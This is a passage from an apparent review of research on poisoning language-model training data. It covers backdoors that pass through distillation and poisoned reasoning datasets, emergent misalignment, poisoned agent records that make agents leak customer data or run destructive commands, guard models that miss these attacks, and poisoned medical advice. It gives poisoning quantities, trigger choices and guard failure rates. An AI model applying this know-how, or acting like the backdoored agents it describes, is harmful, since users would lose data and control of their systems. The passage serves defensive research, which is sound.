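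In the other version, the attacker poisoned 25 examples of a single task, summarising product reviews. The teacher advertised the shop in 69.4 per cent of summaries and the student in 76.9 per cent, with no advertisements on other tasks. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues present this as amplification too, but the results varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

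The attacker needs to place examples in the teacher's training data, perhaps as a contractor. They also need sample questions like those the student's developer will ask the teacher, which might be hard to get for a private project. They don't need to know anything about either model's design.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that most existing backdoors don't reach the student model because its training data rarely contains their triggers. A backdoor can survive if its trigger combines words that are individually common in such data, since each word alone brings out enough of the behaviour for the student to learn it.

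### Correct answers with altered reasoning

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before answering, and developers often train them on public datasets of such reasoning. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the reasoning but left the questions and final answers unchanged, so a developer who checked every answer would find nothing wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 1,000 reasoning examples, including 10 poisoned chemistry problems. For the programming test, they poisoned 200 of 20,000 examples. They then asked about subjects the training questions did not cover.

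| Poisoned training examples | What the attacker wanted | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry problems | Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | 79 |
| Chemistry problems | Misstate a basic concept in chemistry | 43 |
| Chemistry problems | Recommend a commercial VPN, a privacy service | 69 |
| Chemistry problems | Claim that VPNs give complete anonymity | 22 |
| Various programming tasks | Import an unverified code library when collecting web data | 98 |

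False beliefs were harder to implant than recommendations, probably because they compete with correct information from pre-training. The VPN recommendation succeeded even though the training questions had nothing to do with privacy, because the reasoning mentioned the VPN in the middle of a chemistry problem. The model learned to repeat that content in a setting where it fits better. A person reading the reasoning closely might well notice the digression, but such records often run to thousands of tokens, and few people read them in full.

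The poisoned dataset also improved the model's performance. In the VPN experiment, its score rose from 78.0 to 88.2 per cent on a mathematics benchmark and from 39.4 to 51.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with the model before any reasoning training. These gains come from the 990 good examples rather than the poison, but they still give a developer a reason to use the dataset.

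The attacker only has to publish the dataset. Further training did little to remove the effect. After three more epochs on clean reasoning data, the success rate in promoting the textbook fell from 81 to 80 per cent. On a smaller model, preference training with DPO lowered it from 60 to 51 per cent, but the model's mathematics score fell from 63.8 to 51.2. The attack was weaker on smaller models, which also learned less from the good examples.

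Reasoning data can pass on a habit of thought as well as a product name. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained student models on the reasoning and answers of a model that favoured gambles and sometimes made up justifications for them. The students learned to rationalise breaking a rule, even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so that no answer in the data broke any rule.

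### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The code alone wasn't enough to cause this broader effect, which did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

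A specialist could find the flaws in insecure code. But other researchers have since produced the effect with data that contains nothing dangerous, including answers expressing unpopular tastes in music. Draganov and colleagues cite a related experiment in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona.

A popular explanation is that the model learns to imitate unpleasant characters from its pre-training text, and fine-tuning strengthens that ability. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal activity patterns that changed during such fine-tuning in four open models. Patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and those linked to safety became weaker. When the researchers artificially strengthened single patterns in well-behaved models, up to 62 per cent of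 answers became misaligned. Adjusting the patterns in misaligned models returned behaviour almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

This explanation also suggests why a model changes so broadly when it only has to learn to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that broad misalignment is easy to reach because the model already has an internal representation of such characters. Strengthening a character the model already has may take a smaller change than learning a rule that applies only to code.

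In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to that data. They reject the idea that the whole model turns into an evil character. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how similar six models' activations were for 822 test questions and for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer after fine-tuning was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each model, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. When they used a system prompt to make a model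 act evil, distance made no difference.

The format of the data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the datasets they tested, the code versions produced on average 52.5 per cent less misalignment than the advice versions, probably because most test questions look more like requests for advice. In one model, bad medical and bad financial advice shifted the internal activations in very similar ways, but the shift caused by insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one.

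These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Vetter and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that patterns resembling characters can cause misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues show that the effect varies across questions and that no single pattern accounts for every dataset.

An attacker without access to the model could cause emergent misalignment by publishing a narrow dataset or adding enough examples to someone else's. The main drawback is that the attacker can't choose which harmful answers the model will give. A tester who asks ordinary questions may also notice some of those answers, but a trigger reduces that risk. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and found that the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

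## What can poisoned training data make an AI agent do?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a hospital's booking system, over many steps with little supervision. Poisoned training data can make it delete files or send a patient's details to a stranger before anyone reads its output. When Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned a reasoning dataset, their model learned to write programs that import an unverified code library. Someone still had to run those programs, but an agent can run them itself.

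### How a training record teaches an action

The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. It lists the tools in the model's input. When the model writes a correctly formatted tool call, such as a request to look up an order, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the input. The model then writes another call or a message to the user.

Developers fine-tune agents on records of this process. A record alternates between observations, such as the text of a web page or the result of a tool call, and the agent's actions. Developers usually use the same loss as in instruction tuning, with everything that has happened so far as the instruction and the next action as the desired response. To poison a record, an attacker puts a trigger in one of the observations and a harmful tool call straight after it. Training then makes that call more likely whenever the agent reads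 the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent, because the trigger can be in a web page or file that the agent opens during ordinary work.

A poisoned agent can do harm without anyone believing a false statement, because its tool calls take effect as soon as the harness executes them. A model can mention a brand in many ways, but a call with the wrong tool name or format produces only an error. The attacker therefore has to know which tools the victim's agent will have, which is often easy to find out because anyone can run the popular harnesses and look.

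Research on poisoned programming tools is older than today's agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists work by Schuster and colleagues among the early studies. In 2020 they poisoned the training data of code-completion tools, which suggest the next piece of a program as a programmer types. The poisoned tools suggested insecure settings, which the programmer could still reject.

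### Agents that leak customers' data

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send users' data to an attacker's server. They used two standard benchmarks: τ-Bench, in which the agent uses a company's tools to help a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites. The main experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured task success (the share of tasks the agent completed) and attack success (the share of tasks in which it sent data to the attacker's address).

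They first tested an attacker who supplies some of the training records, as a malicious data vendor could. For the shop, they added poisoned records to 4,000 clean ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, worked in 1 per cent of tasks with 80, and worked in 97 per cent with 100. The web dataset contained 45,000 single steps, each an observation and an action. The attack needed at least 225 poisoned steps to work at all on this dataset, and 454 were enough for 99 per cent success. These numbers are higher than the few dozen examples that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in a chat model, but one person could still write that many.

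Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned shop records, the attack succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts against a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99 per cent against models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6 per cent of the shop tasks before fine-tuning and 41.7 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data. The poisoned versions completed between 35.4 and 39.1 per cent. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned and clean results as matching, which slightly overstates the similarity, although the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Developers would rarely have a clean version to compare with, so they would usually see only a large improvement on the original model.

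Ordinary-looking text worked much better as a trigger than a random string of characters. When 5 per cent of the web data was poisoned, attacks succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time with the ordinary text and 8.4 per cent of the time with a random string of the same length. Fu and colleagues saw the opposite tendency in preference data, where triggers that looked out of place worked better. A random string may not stand out in web pages, which already contain many meaningless codes.

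### How a web page can poison the teacher

An attacker can also poison a student agent's training data through a web page that its teacher visits. If the teacher obeys an instruction hidden in the page, its record shows that page followed by the harmful action, and the student learns to do the same. A prompt injection that worked on the teacher during data collection can therefore have a lasting effect on the student's behavior. Boisvert and colleagues call this "environment poisoning".

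In the shop test, the researchers hid an instruction in the output of one tool, which poisoned 200 of the 4,000 records. The web test was harder for the attacker because it included quality checks. Copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored the sites, another copy inferred what goal each series of steps might serve, and another discarded series that made little sense. Even so, 1,242 of the roughly 54,000 steps in the dataset were poisoned, or 2.3 per cent.

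After training, the student carried out the attacker's instruction in 100 per cent of shop tasks and 91.65 per cent of web tasks. The same instruction had already worked on the untrained student in 17 and 41 per cent of tasks respectively, so part of the final rate is ordinary prompt injection. Training also raised task success from 22.6 to 43.8 per cent in the shop and from 0.6 to 16.3 per cent on the web.

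A student trained on clean records would have been a better comparison than the untrained web student, which could hardly do anything. Clean training might also have made the student more likely to follow instructions it found on a page. The researchers tested the student with the same text that had fooled the teacher, including the instruction itself, so their results show that it became much more obedient to that text, but not that it would obey a different injection or respond to a harmless-looking phrase. The attacker has to get the text in front of both the teacher and the student, which might only require leaving it on a page that both visit.

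### What the safeguards caught

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guard models, language models that flag harmful text, as filters for the training data. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each one caught and the share of clean examples it flagged by mistake. "Direct" means the attacker wrote the poisoned examples, and "environment" means a teacher produced them after reading a hidden instruction.

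| Guard model | Data | Direct: caught (%) | Direct: false alarms (%) | Environment: caught (%) | Environment: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Web | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AprielGuard | Web | 3.2 | 0.6 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | Web | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Web | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Granite Guardian | Shop | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
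| AprielGuard | Shop | 4.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | Shop | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Shop | 7.8 | 51.8 | 20.8 | 50.3 |

Most of the guards flagged poisoned examples no more often than clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop data because of the addresses and card numbers in it, which a shop's agent handles routinely. Two of the guards missed every hidden instruction, and the researchers suggest that the instructions manipulated the guards as well.

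AprielGuard did much better on the web, where it caught 69.3 per cent of the 1,242 environment-poisoned steps with no false alarms. About 380 would have remained. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is more than enough for an attack, but they didn't train a model on the filtered data. Their direct attack was only beginning to work with 225 poisoned steps and worked almost every time with 454, so the result with 380 is hard to predict. Their argument is stronger for the shop, where 100 poisoned records had been enough for a direct attack and the best filter would have left 158.

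Other guards inspected the agent's observations and actions while it worked and stopped the task if they found something harmful. With LlamaFirewall or Granite Guardian, the attack success rate in the shop stayed at 100 per cent for a heavily poisoned model. On the web, these guards reduced it from 100 to 94 and 95 per cent.

The researchers also used three versions of GPT-5 to judge the agent's behaviour. On the web, GPT-5 mini caught every attack and GPT-5 nano caught 89 per cent, while the full GPT-5 caught only 29 per cent. None of them raised a false alarm. In the shop, nano caught 87.5 per cent of attacks but also flagged 59 per cent of legitimate behaviour. GPT-5 caught 23 per cent of attacks and flagged 34 per cent of legitimate behaviour, while mini caught no attacks and flagged 89 per cent of legitimate behaviour.

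Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since sending out a customer's details can be part of the job or a theft. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also gave the judges different instructions on the two benchmarks. They told the web judges to look for attempts to smuggle data out, but didn't include such attempts in the shop judges' list of things to look for. A judge with better instructions might have done better on the shop benchmark.

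### Coding agents that attack their user's computer

A coding agent usually has wider access than a shop assistant because it has to edit files and run commands. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested what a poisoned coding model could do to the computer of someone who downloads it. In their setup, the attacker controls all of the training and publishes the finished checkpoint. Three of the researchers also contributed to the Microsoft post by Minnich and colleagues on poisoned datasets and checkpoints.

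The researchers used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary user's hardware. They fine-tuned both models on about 2,400 records of correctly solved programming tasks, to which they added poisoned records. In the poisoned records, the trigger appeared in the result of a tool call, and the agent responded by running a harmful command. The researchers tested three commands. One deleted the folder the agent was working in. Another changed the computer's settings to send the attacker a copy of every command the user ran afterwards. The third opened a connection through which the attacker could control the computer.

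The table shows how often each attack worked on five open-source projects that were not in the training data.

| Effect of the command | 4B model, 600 poisoned records (%) | 4B model, 1,200 poisoned records (%) | 9B model, 600 poisoned records (%) | 9B model, 1,200 poisoned records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Leak the user's commands | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
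| Give the attacker control | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

The agents almost never ran these commands without the trigger. When the command leaked data or gave the attacker control, the agent could still finish the task, so a user might see only working code.

This attack needed far more poisoned data than the attack on the shop. Poisoned records made up about 17 per cent of the training data when there were 600 of them and 25 per cent when there were 1,200, with the total including the clean records that the researchers paired with them. With 240 or fewer poisoned records, the leak never worked on an unfamiliar project, but it sometimes worked on tasks similar to the training data.

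The need to work in unfamiliar settings probably explains much of the difference. Boisvert and colleagues mostly tested their shop agents on new tasks in the same shop. When they gave airline tasks to agents whose training data included 200 poisoned shop records, attack success fell from 47 to 1 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 99.7 to 82 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one.

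The Qwen3.5 models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the attack depended on this reasoning. In the poisoned records, it explicitly mentioned the trigger and the harmful command. When Syros and colleagues left it out, the success rate for leaking commands on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8 to 1.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 84.1 per cent to zero for the larger one. Software that reads an agent's reasoning might therefore catch this attack, although Syros and colleagues note that other researchers have built backdoors that the visible reasoning doesn't reveal.

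An attacker can't choose which harness a victim will use, but the attack can work in harnesses other than the one that produced the poisoned records. Those records came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where the attack worked in 97 per cent of tests with the smaller model and 91 per cent with the larger. The rates were 74 and 77 per cent in Pi, an open-source harness. They were 37 and 63 per cent in OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different format for commands.

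The researchers also restricted the backdoor to one harness by training the models to act on the trigger only if the harness offered a particular tool that Claude Code has. With that tool available, the attack worked in 62.8 per cent of tests on the smaller model and 95.0 per cent on the larger. Without it, or in Pi, the attack never worked. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another could miss such a backdoor.

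### Does further training remove the backdoor?

A developer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint will usually fine-tune it on clean data, which might remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on models they had heavily poisoned. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the τ-Bench model still leaked data in more than 90 per cent of airline tasks. The web model still leaked data in every task, even though its clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

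The τ-Bench result is weaker than it looks, because the clean training used a learning rate ten times lower than the training that planted the backdoor, and only 70 of the clean examples were about airlines. The web result doesn't have these problems, but that model was trained on about 11,000 poisoned steps. A backdoor planted with a few hundred might be easier to remove.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that clean fine-tuning substantially reduced attack success in software-engineering agents. Reinforcement learning afterwards often preserved the remaining backdoor and sometimes strengthened it. An attacker could also prepare for the developer's training by refining the backdoored model before releasing it, which raised the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent. Backdoors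 introduced in pre-training can also survive clean training, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026).

Reinforcement learning typically rewards an agent for finishing a task. If the trigger never appears during training, the agent never takes the harmful action, so the training can't discourage it. Even if the trigger does appear, an agent that leaks data and then completes the task can still earn the full reward. Boisvert and colleagues therefore predicted that such training was unlikely to remove their backdoors.

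The *Kerkoporta* results fit the prediction. Poisoning lowered the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python projects, from 42.9 to 38.1 per cent. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9 per cent, and attack success rose from 94.8 to 96.2 per cent. On a test of command-line tasks, the model finished at 35.6 per cent, above its original score of 31.0. Syros and colleagues say such gains give victims a reason to adopt the poisoned model.

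The larger model recovered less. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 54.3 to 47.4 per cent and was still 47.3 per cent after 22 steps of reinforcement learning. The claim that reinforcement learning restores most of the lost performance therefore holds for this model only when tasks that ran out of time are excluded. Attack success barely changed, at 83.8 per cent. The attacker ran this training, and it was short. A developer's own reinforcement learning could last much longer and might have a different effect.

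Boisvert and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoor in their fine-tuned models with a method called Watch the Weights. It compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of the clean τ-Bench tasks and every clean web task. The method learns what normal activity looks like from sample data, and the samples were too different from the tasks the agents did.

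### Limiting what the agent may do

A developer who can't be sure that a model hasn't been poisoned can limit the damage it could cause. Syros and colleagues point out that a malicious tool call can do only what the agent's privileges allow, but these are often the same as the user's. They recommend running agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and giving them only the tools they need. They also recommend checking where a model came from, screening its behaviour, and testing it in the harness that will run it.

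The poisoned web agent could leak users' data only because it had a tool for sending data to outside servers. The original agent had no such tool, so Boisvert and colleagues added one. They argue that this is realistic because companies increasingly give agents such tools. Without the tool, the same poisoned model would have made a call that the harness couldn't execute.

Blocking outside connections would still leave other attacks possible. Boisvert and colleagues list unauthorised changes to permissions, deleted data, account takeovers, and sensitive emails sent through an approved service. Restricting an agent's permissions works best when the harmful action needs a tool that the job doesn't. The hospital's letter-writing agent has to read patient records and save drafts, but a member of staff can send the letters, so the agent needs no access to email. But an agent that manages appointments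 has to be able to cancel them, and no permission setting can block only the harmful cancellations.

The same limit applies to coding agents. A sandbox without network access would probably stop an attacker from taking control of the computer or receiving the user's commands. The agent could still delete its working folder, because it needs to change files there, but the user could restore the files from a backup that the agent can't reach. Neither team measured how much these restrictions reduce the harm.

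Restrictions also leave the backdoor in the weights. When Syros and colleagues removed the one tool their restricted backdoor depended on, attack success dropped to zero, and the model would have passed a test without the tool. Restoring the tool made the attack work again. A hospital that starts with a tightly restricted agent and adds tools as staff come to trust it should repeat its security tests with each addition. Months of good behaviour with fewer tools are weak evidence of how the agent will behave with more.

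## What happens when the poisoned data teaches medical or other expert knowledge?

A hospital can stop an agent from sending emails by removing its email tool, but no permission setting can stop it from writing a wrong dose in a discharge letter, so someone has to notice the error. Far fewer people can recognize a wrong dose than an advertisement for a fast-food chain, and most of those who can are too busy to read training data.

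### Why false expert statements are hard to catch

A false medical statement can look just like a true one. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example of an X-ray report that the researchers altered. The original describes clear lungs and a heart of normal size. The altered version keeps the structure and vocabulary but describes mild abnormalities in both. A specialist who read it without seeing the X-ray would have little chance of telling that it was false. The researchers designed the attack for a document store, but such reports would be just as hard to spot in training data.

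Software that looks for odd wording has the same problem. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5 to 10 per cent of the training data for several small models and tested different filters, including ONION, which looks for words that don't fit their context. When the triggers were rare nonsense words in film reviews, ONION cut the attack success rate on the MobileBERT model from 100 to 4.6 per cent. When the trigger was an everyday medical word that pushed diagnoses towards high blood pressure, ONION only cut the rate from 95.8 to 68.5 per cent. The researchers' own filter, which measures how strongly each word affects the model's prediction, cut it to 24.6 per cent.

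Afane and colleagues also trained seven chatbots, none with more than about a billion parameters, to refer some patients to a particular clinic. A referral breaks no safety rule, so a filter for harmful content has no basis for flagging it. The success rates are uncertain because the paper reports 31 to 100 per cent in its main results but a peak of 46 per cent in its discussion of the same attack.

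Specialist subjects may also have few sources. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted medical terms in The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and found that the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. If only 40 documents in a training set mention a drug, an attacker who adds 10 false ones controls a fifth of the documents that mention it.

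### Medical models that learn bad advice

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) carried out what they believed was the first attack of this kind on a text-generating clinical model. They used BioGPT, a biomedical model based on GPT-2 (2019), and fine-tuned one version on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. Following the method Shu and colleagues had used to advertise a fast-food brand, they had another language model write plausible answers that included an unsuitable treatment. The poisoned models named the planted treatments much more often than the clean models did. One recommended an unrelated drug for diarrhoea and made up an explanation of how it worked.

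Das and colleagues concluded that the poisoned answers were extremely hard to tell from clean ones. This is true of their fluency, but in the version trained on the clinic's notes, a measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because BioGPT is far weaker than the models hospitals would consider today.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative experiment. The researchers had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from an American hospital's intensive care records. For each note, they generated an honest and a malicious response to each of three requests. The malicious responses advised against the COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs, or ordered a list of unnecessary scans. The researchers fine-tuned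 eight models on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200. The attack used no trigger, so it was meant to work on every patient.

The table shows how often each model recommended the vaccine, the dangerous drugs and an ultrasound scan after training on honest or malicious responses. The malicious training sets appear to have contained no honest responses.

| Model | Vaccine: honest (%) | Vaccine: malicious (%) | Drugs: honest (%) | Drugs: malicious (%) | Ultrasound: honest (%) | Ultrasound: malicious (%) |
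|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 60.2 | 49.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 77.1 | 19.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100.0 | 12.9 | 5.5 | 94.5 | 36.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 93.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 80.1 | 19.4 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 91.0 | 23.9 | 90.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 85.1 | 19.9 | 79.6 |
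| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 74.1 | 23.9 | 84.6 |

PMC-Llama's extra medical training gave it no obvious protection. The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from medical journals, so they had learned more than the style of one hospital's notes. They also gave medical reasons for their advice. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tell honest responses from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1 per cent. Guessing would get about half right, so this figure probably means GPT-4 identified fewer than 1 per cent of the malicious responses.

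An attacker could hardly replace all of a hospital's training data, so the results for smaller poisoned shares matter more. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share rose, and those for CT scans and X-rays levelled off only when about 75 per cent of the data was poisoned. Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks on complicated medical tasks need more poisoned data than attacks on general ones. Another explanation is that the honest responses in the mixed training sets answered the same kind of request as the malicious ones, with no trigger to separate them, and so directly counteracted them. Clean data would do much less to counteract a wrong dose for one rare drug, but this experiment didn't test such a narrow attack.

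Standard medical tests would not have exposed the poisoned models. GPT-4o scored 78.9 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after training on the malicious vaccine advice and 81.9 per cent after training on the honest advice. The version trained to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its honest counterpart on all three tests. Yang and colleagues describe the differences as negligible, but one drop, from 67.7 to 61.2 per cent on questions about medical research, is probably too large to be chance. Even so, a hospital with only the poisoned model would see a respectable score and have nothing to compare it with.

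In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest values in the adapter's weights grew as the poisoned share of the training data rose from zero to 50 and then 100 per cent. Shrinking the largest weights reduced the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100 to 72 per cent but had less effect on the other attacks. The researchers point out that without a clean model for comparison, nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large. Rewording the inputs also weakened the attacks, especially on GPT-4o, but an attacker who prepared for this could remove most of the benefit.

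### Medical misinformation in pre-training text

The best-known medical result, from Alber and colleagues, concerns pre-training. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles about general medicine, neurosurgery or medications and mixed them into The Pile, where they made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the text. They then trained six models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 31 billion tokens. According to TechSpot, the models gave more harmful answers on both the targeted subjects and other medical subjects.

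The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data that worked, using vaccine misinformation and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of those tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with 2,000 false articles raised harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This most likely means 4.8 percentage points, because people judged only hundreds of passages, too few to detect a relative rise that small. At the price the researchers paid for their articles, 2,000 would cost less than $4.

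*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the study's poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. This suggests that benchmarks may fail to detect poisoning, but models this small probably guess the answers to many medical exam questions, so their scores had little room to fall. Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o are better evidence that a capable medical model can still score well on medical benchmarks after learning dangerous advice.

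Alber and colleagues also tried three ways to correct the poisoned models. They told one model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned a second, more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 good medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful answers. The first two methods had little chance of working because the model had no instruction tuning and had not learned to follow directions or make good use of supplied text. The third result matters more to a hospital that downloads a poisoned model, since it suggests that fine-tuning on good medical data may not be enough to correct it.

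### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success checking answers after the model wrote them. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts linked by a relation, such as "aspirin", "may treat" and "headache". Their graph, built by software from the medical literature, had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

The check first uses GPT-4 to break an answer into statements of the same form. An embedding model then matches the terms in each statement to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the resulting fact, the statement passes. The graph would not contain a claim that aspirin treats a bleeding stroke, so the check would flag it as potentially harmful. The check reverses the verdict for negative statements, so a claim that aspirin does not treat a bleeding stroke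 would pass.

On whole passages, the check flagged 91.9 per cent of the harmful ones, a share known as its recall, $R$. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3 per cent really were harmful, which is its precision, $P$. A common score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The check scored 0.857, where 1 is perfect. These figures would be worse in a hospital. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1 per cent, they imply that about 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If 50 of the hospital's 1,000 discharge letters contained a harmful statement, a check with the same error rates would catch about 46 of them but also hold up more than 500 harmless letters.

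Most mistakes seem to come from extracting statements from ordinary prose, or from true facts missing from the graph, rather than from the comparison with the graph. When the researchers took statements straight from the graph and shuffled some to make false ones, the $F_1$ score rose to 0.993. The choice of graph also matters, as another one, maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, contained only about 11 per cent of the true statements.

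A knowledge graph would also miss much of the bad advice in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The poisoned models sometimes recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. The claim "ibuprofen treats pain" would pass the check because it is true, even though the drug is wrong for those patients. Recommendations for unnecessary scans are even harder to catch because they may contain no false statement.

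### Later training on specialist documents

Much of what happens in pre-training should also happen when a developer trains an existing model further on specialist documents, because the loss is the same. The percentage of poisoned data is harder to carry over. If a hospital trains on 100 million tokens of guidelines and notes, 0.001 per cent is 1,000 tokens, which is shorter than two of the false articles in the vaccine experiment. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, so the count of 2,000 articles may be a better guide than the percentage. But the hospital's model has already learned a good deal of medicine, which the poison has to overcome.

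Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how hard it is to overwrite facts a model already knows. They took four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on texts about 52 facts, some giving the right answer and others a plausible wrong one. When 10 per cent of the texts were false, the models gave the wrong answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The figure was 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and above 55 per cent when at least nine in ten were. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 per cent upwards, which these results contradict.)

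About a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the share of wrong answers was close to the share of false texts, at least up to 50 per cent. The same pattern would explain why Yang and colleagues needed so much poisoned data. Changing a fact that appears in many good documents takes a lot of false text, but changing one that appears in only a few should take much less.

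Churina and colleagues found that well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones, which appears to count against this. But their experiment gave every fact the same mix of true and false texts, so it couldn't show what happens when few true documents cover a subject.

Larger models can also absorb false technical claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to control a model's beliefs rather than how to attack a model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that supported a false claim. The model then used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. After learning a wrong baking temperature, for example, it could use that temperature in code for a smart oven.

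Plausible technical falsehoods mostly persisted when the researchers told the model it had learned something false, or had another model argue with it for four turns. Blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, often didn't. A subtly wrong dose is more like a plausible falsehood, so the errors that are hardest for a reviewer to notice may also be the hardest to correct in conversation with the model. But the experiment used 40,000 consistent documents, far more than a freelancer could slip into a hospital's data, and it doesn't establish how few would be enough.

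### Wrong advice in finance and law

Most experiments in other professions study bad data in general, with no attacker and no trigger. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in finance, health, law and programming. They varied the share of wrong answers and used either obvious or subtle errors, except in programming, where all the errors were obvious. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged dangerous or harmful, calculated from the paper's counts.

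| Wrong training examples (%) | Finance: obvious | Finance: subtle | Health: obvious | Health: subtle | Law: obvious | Law: subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
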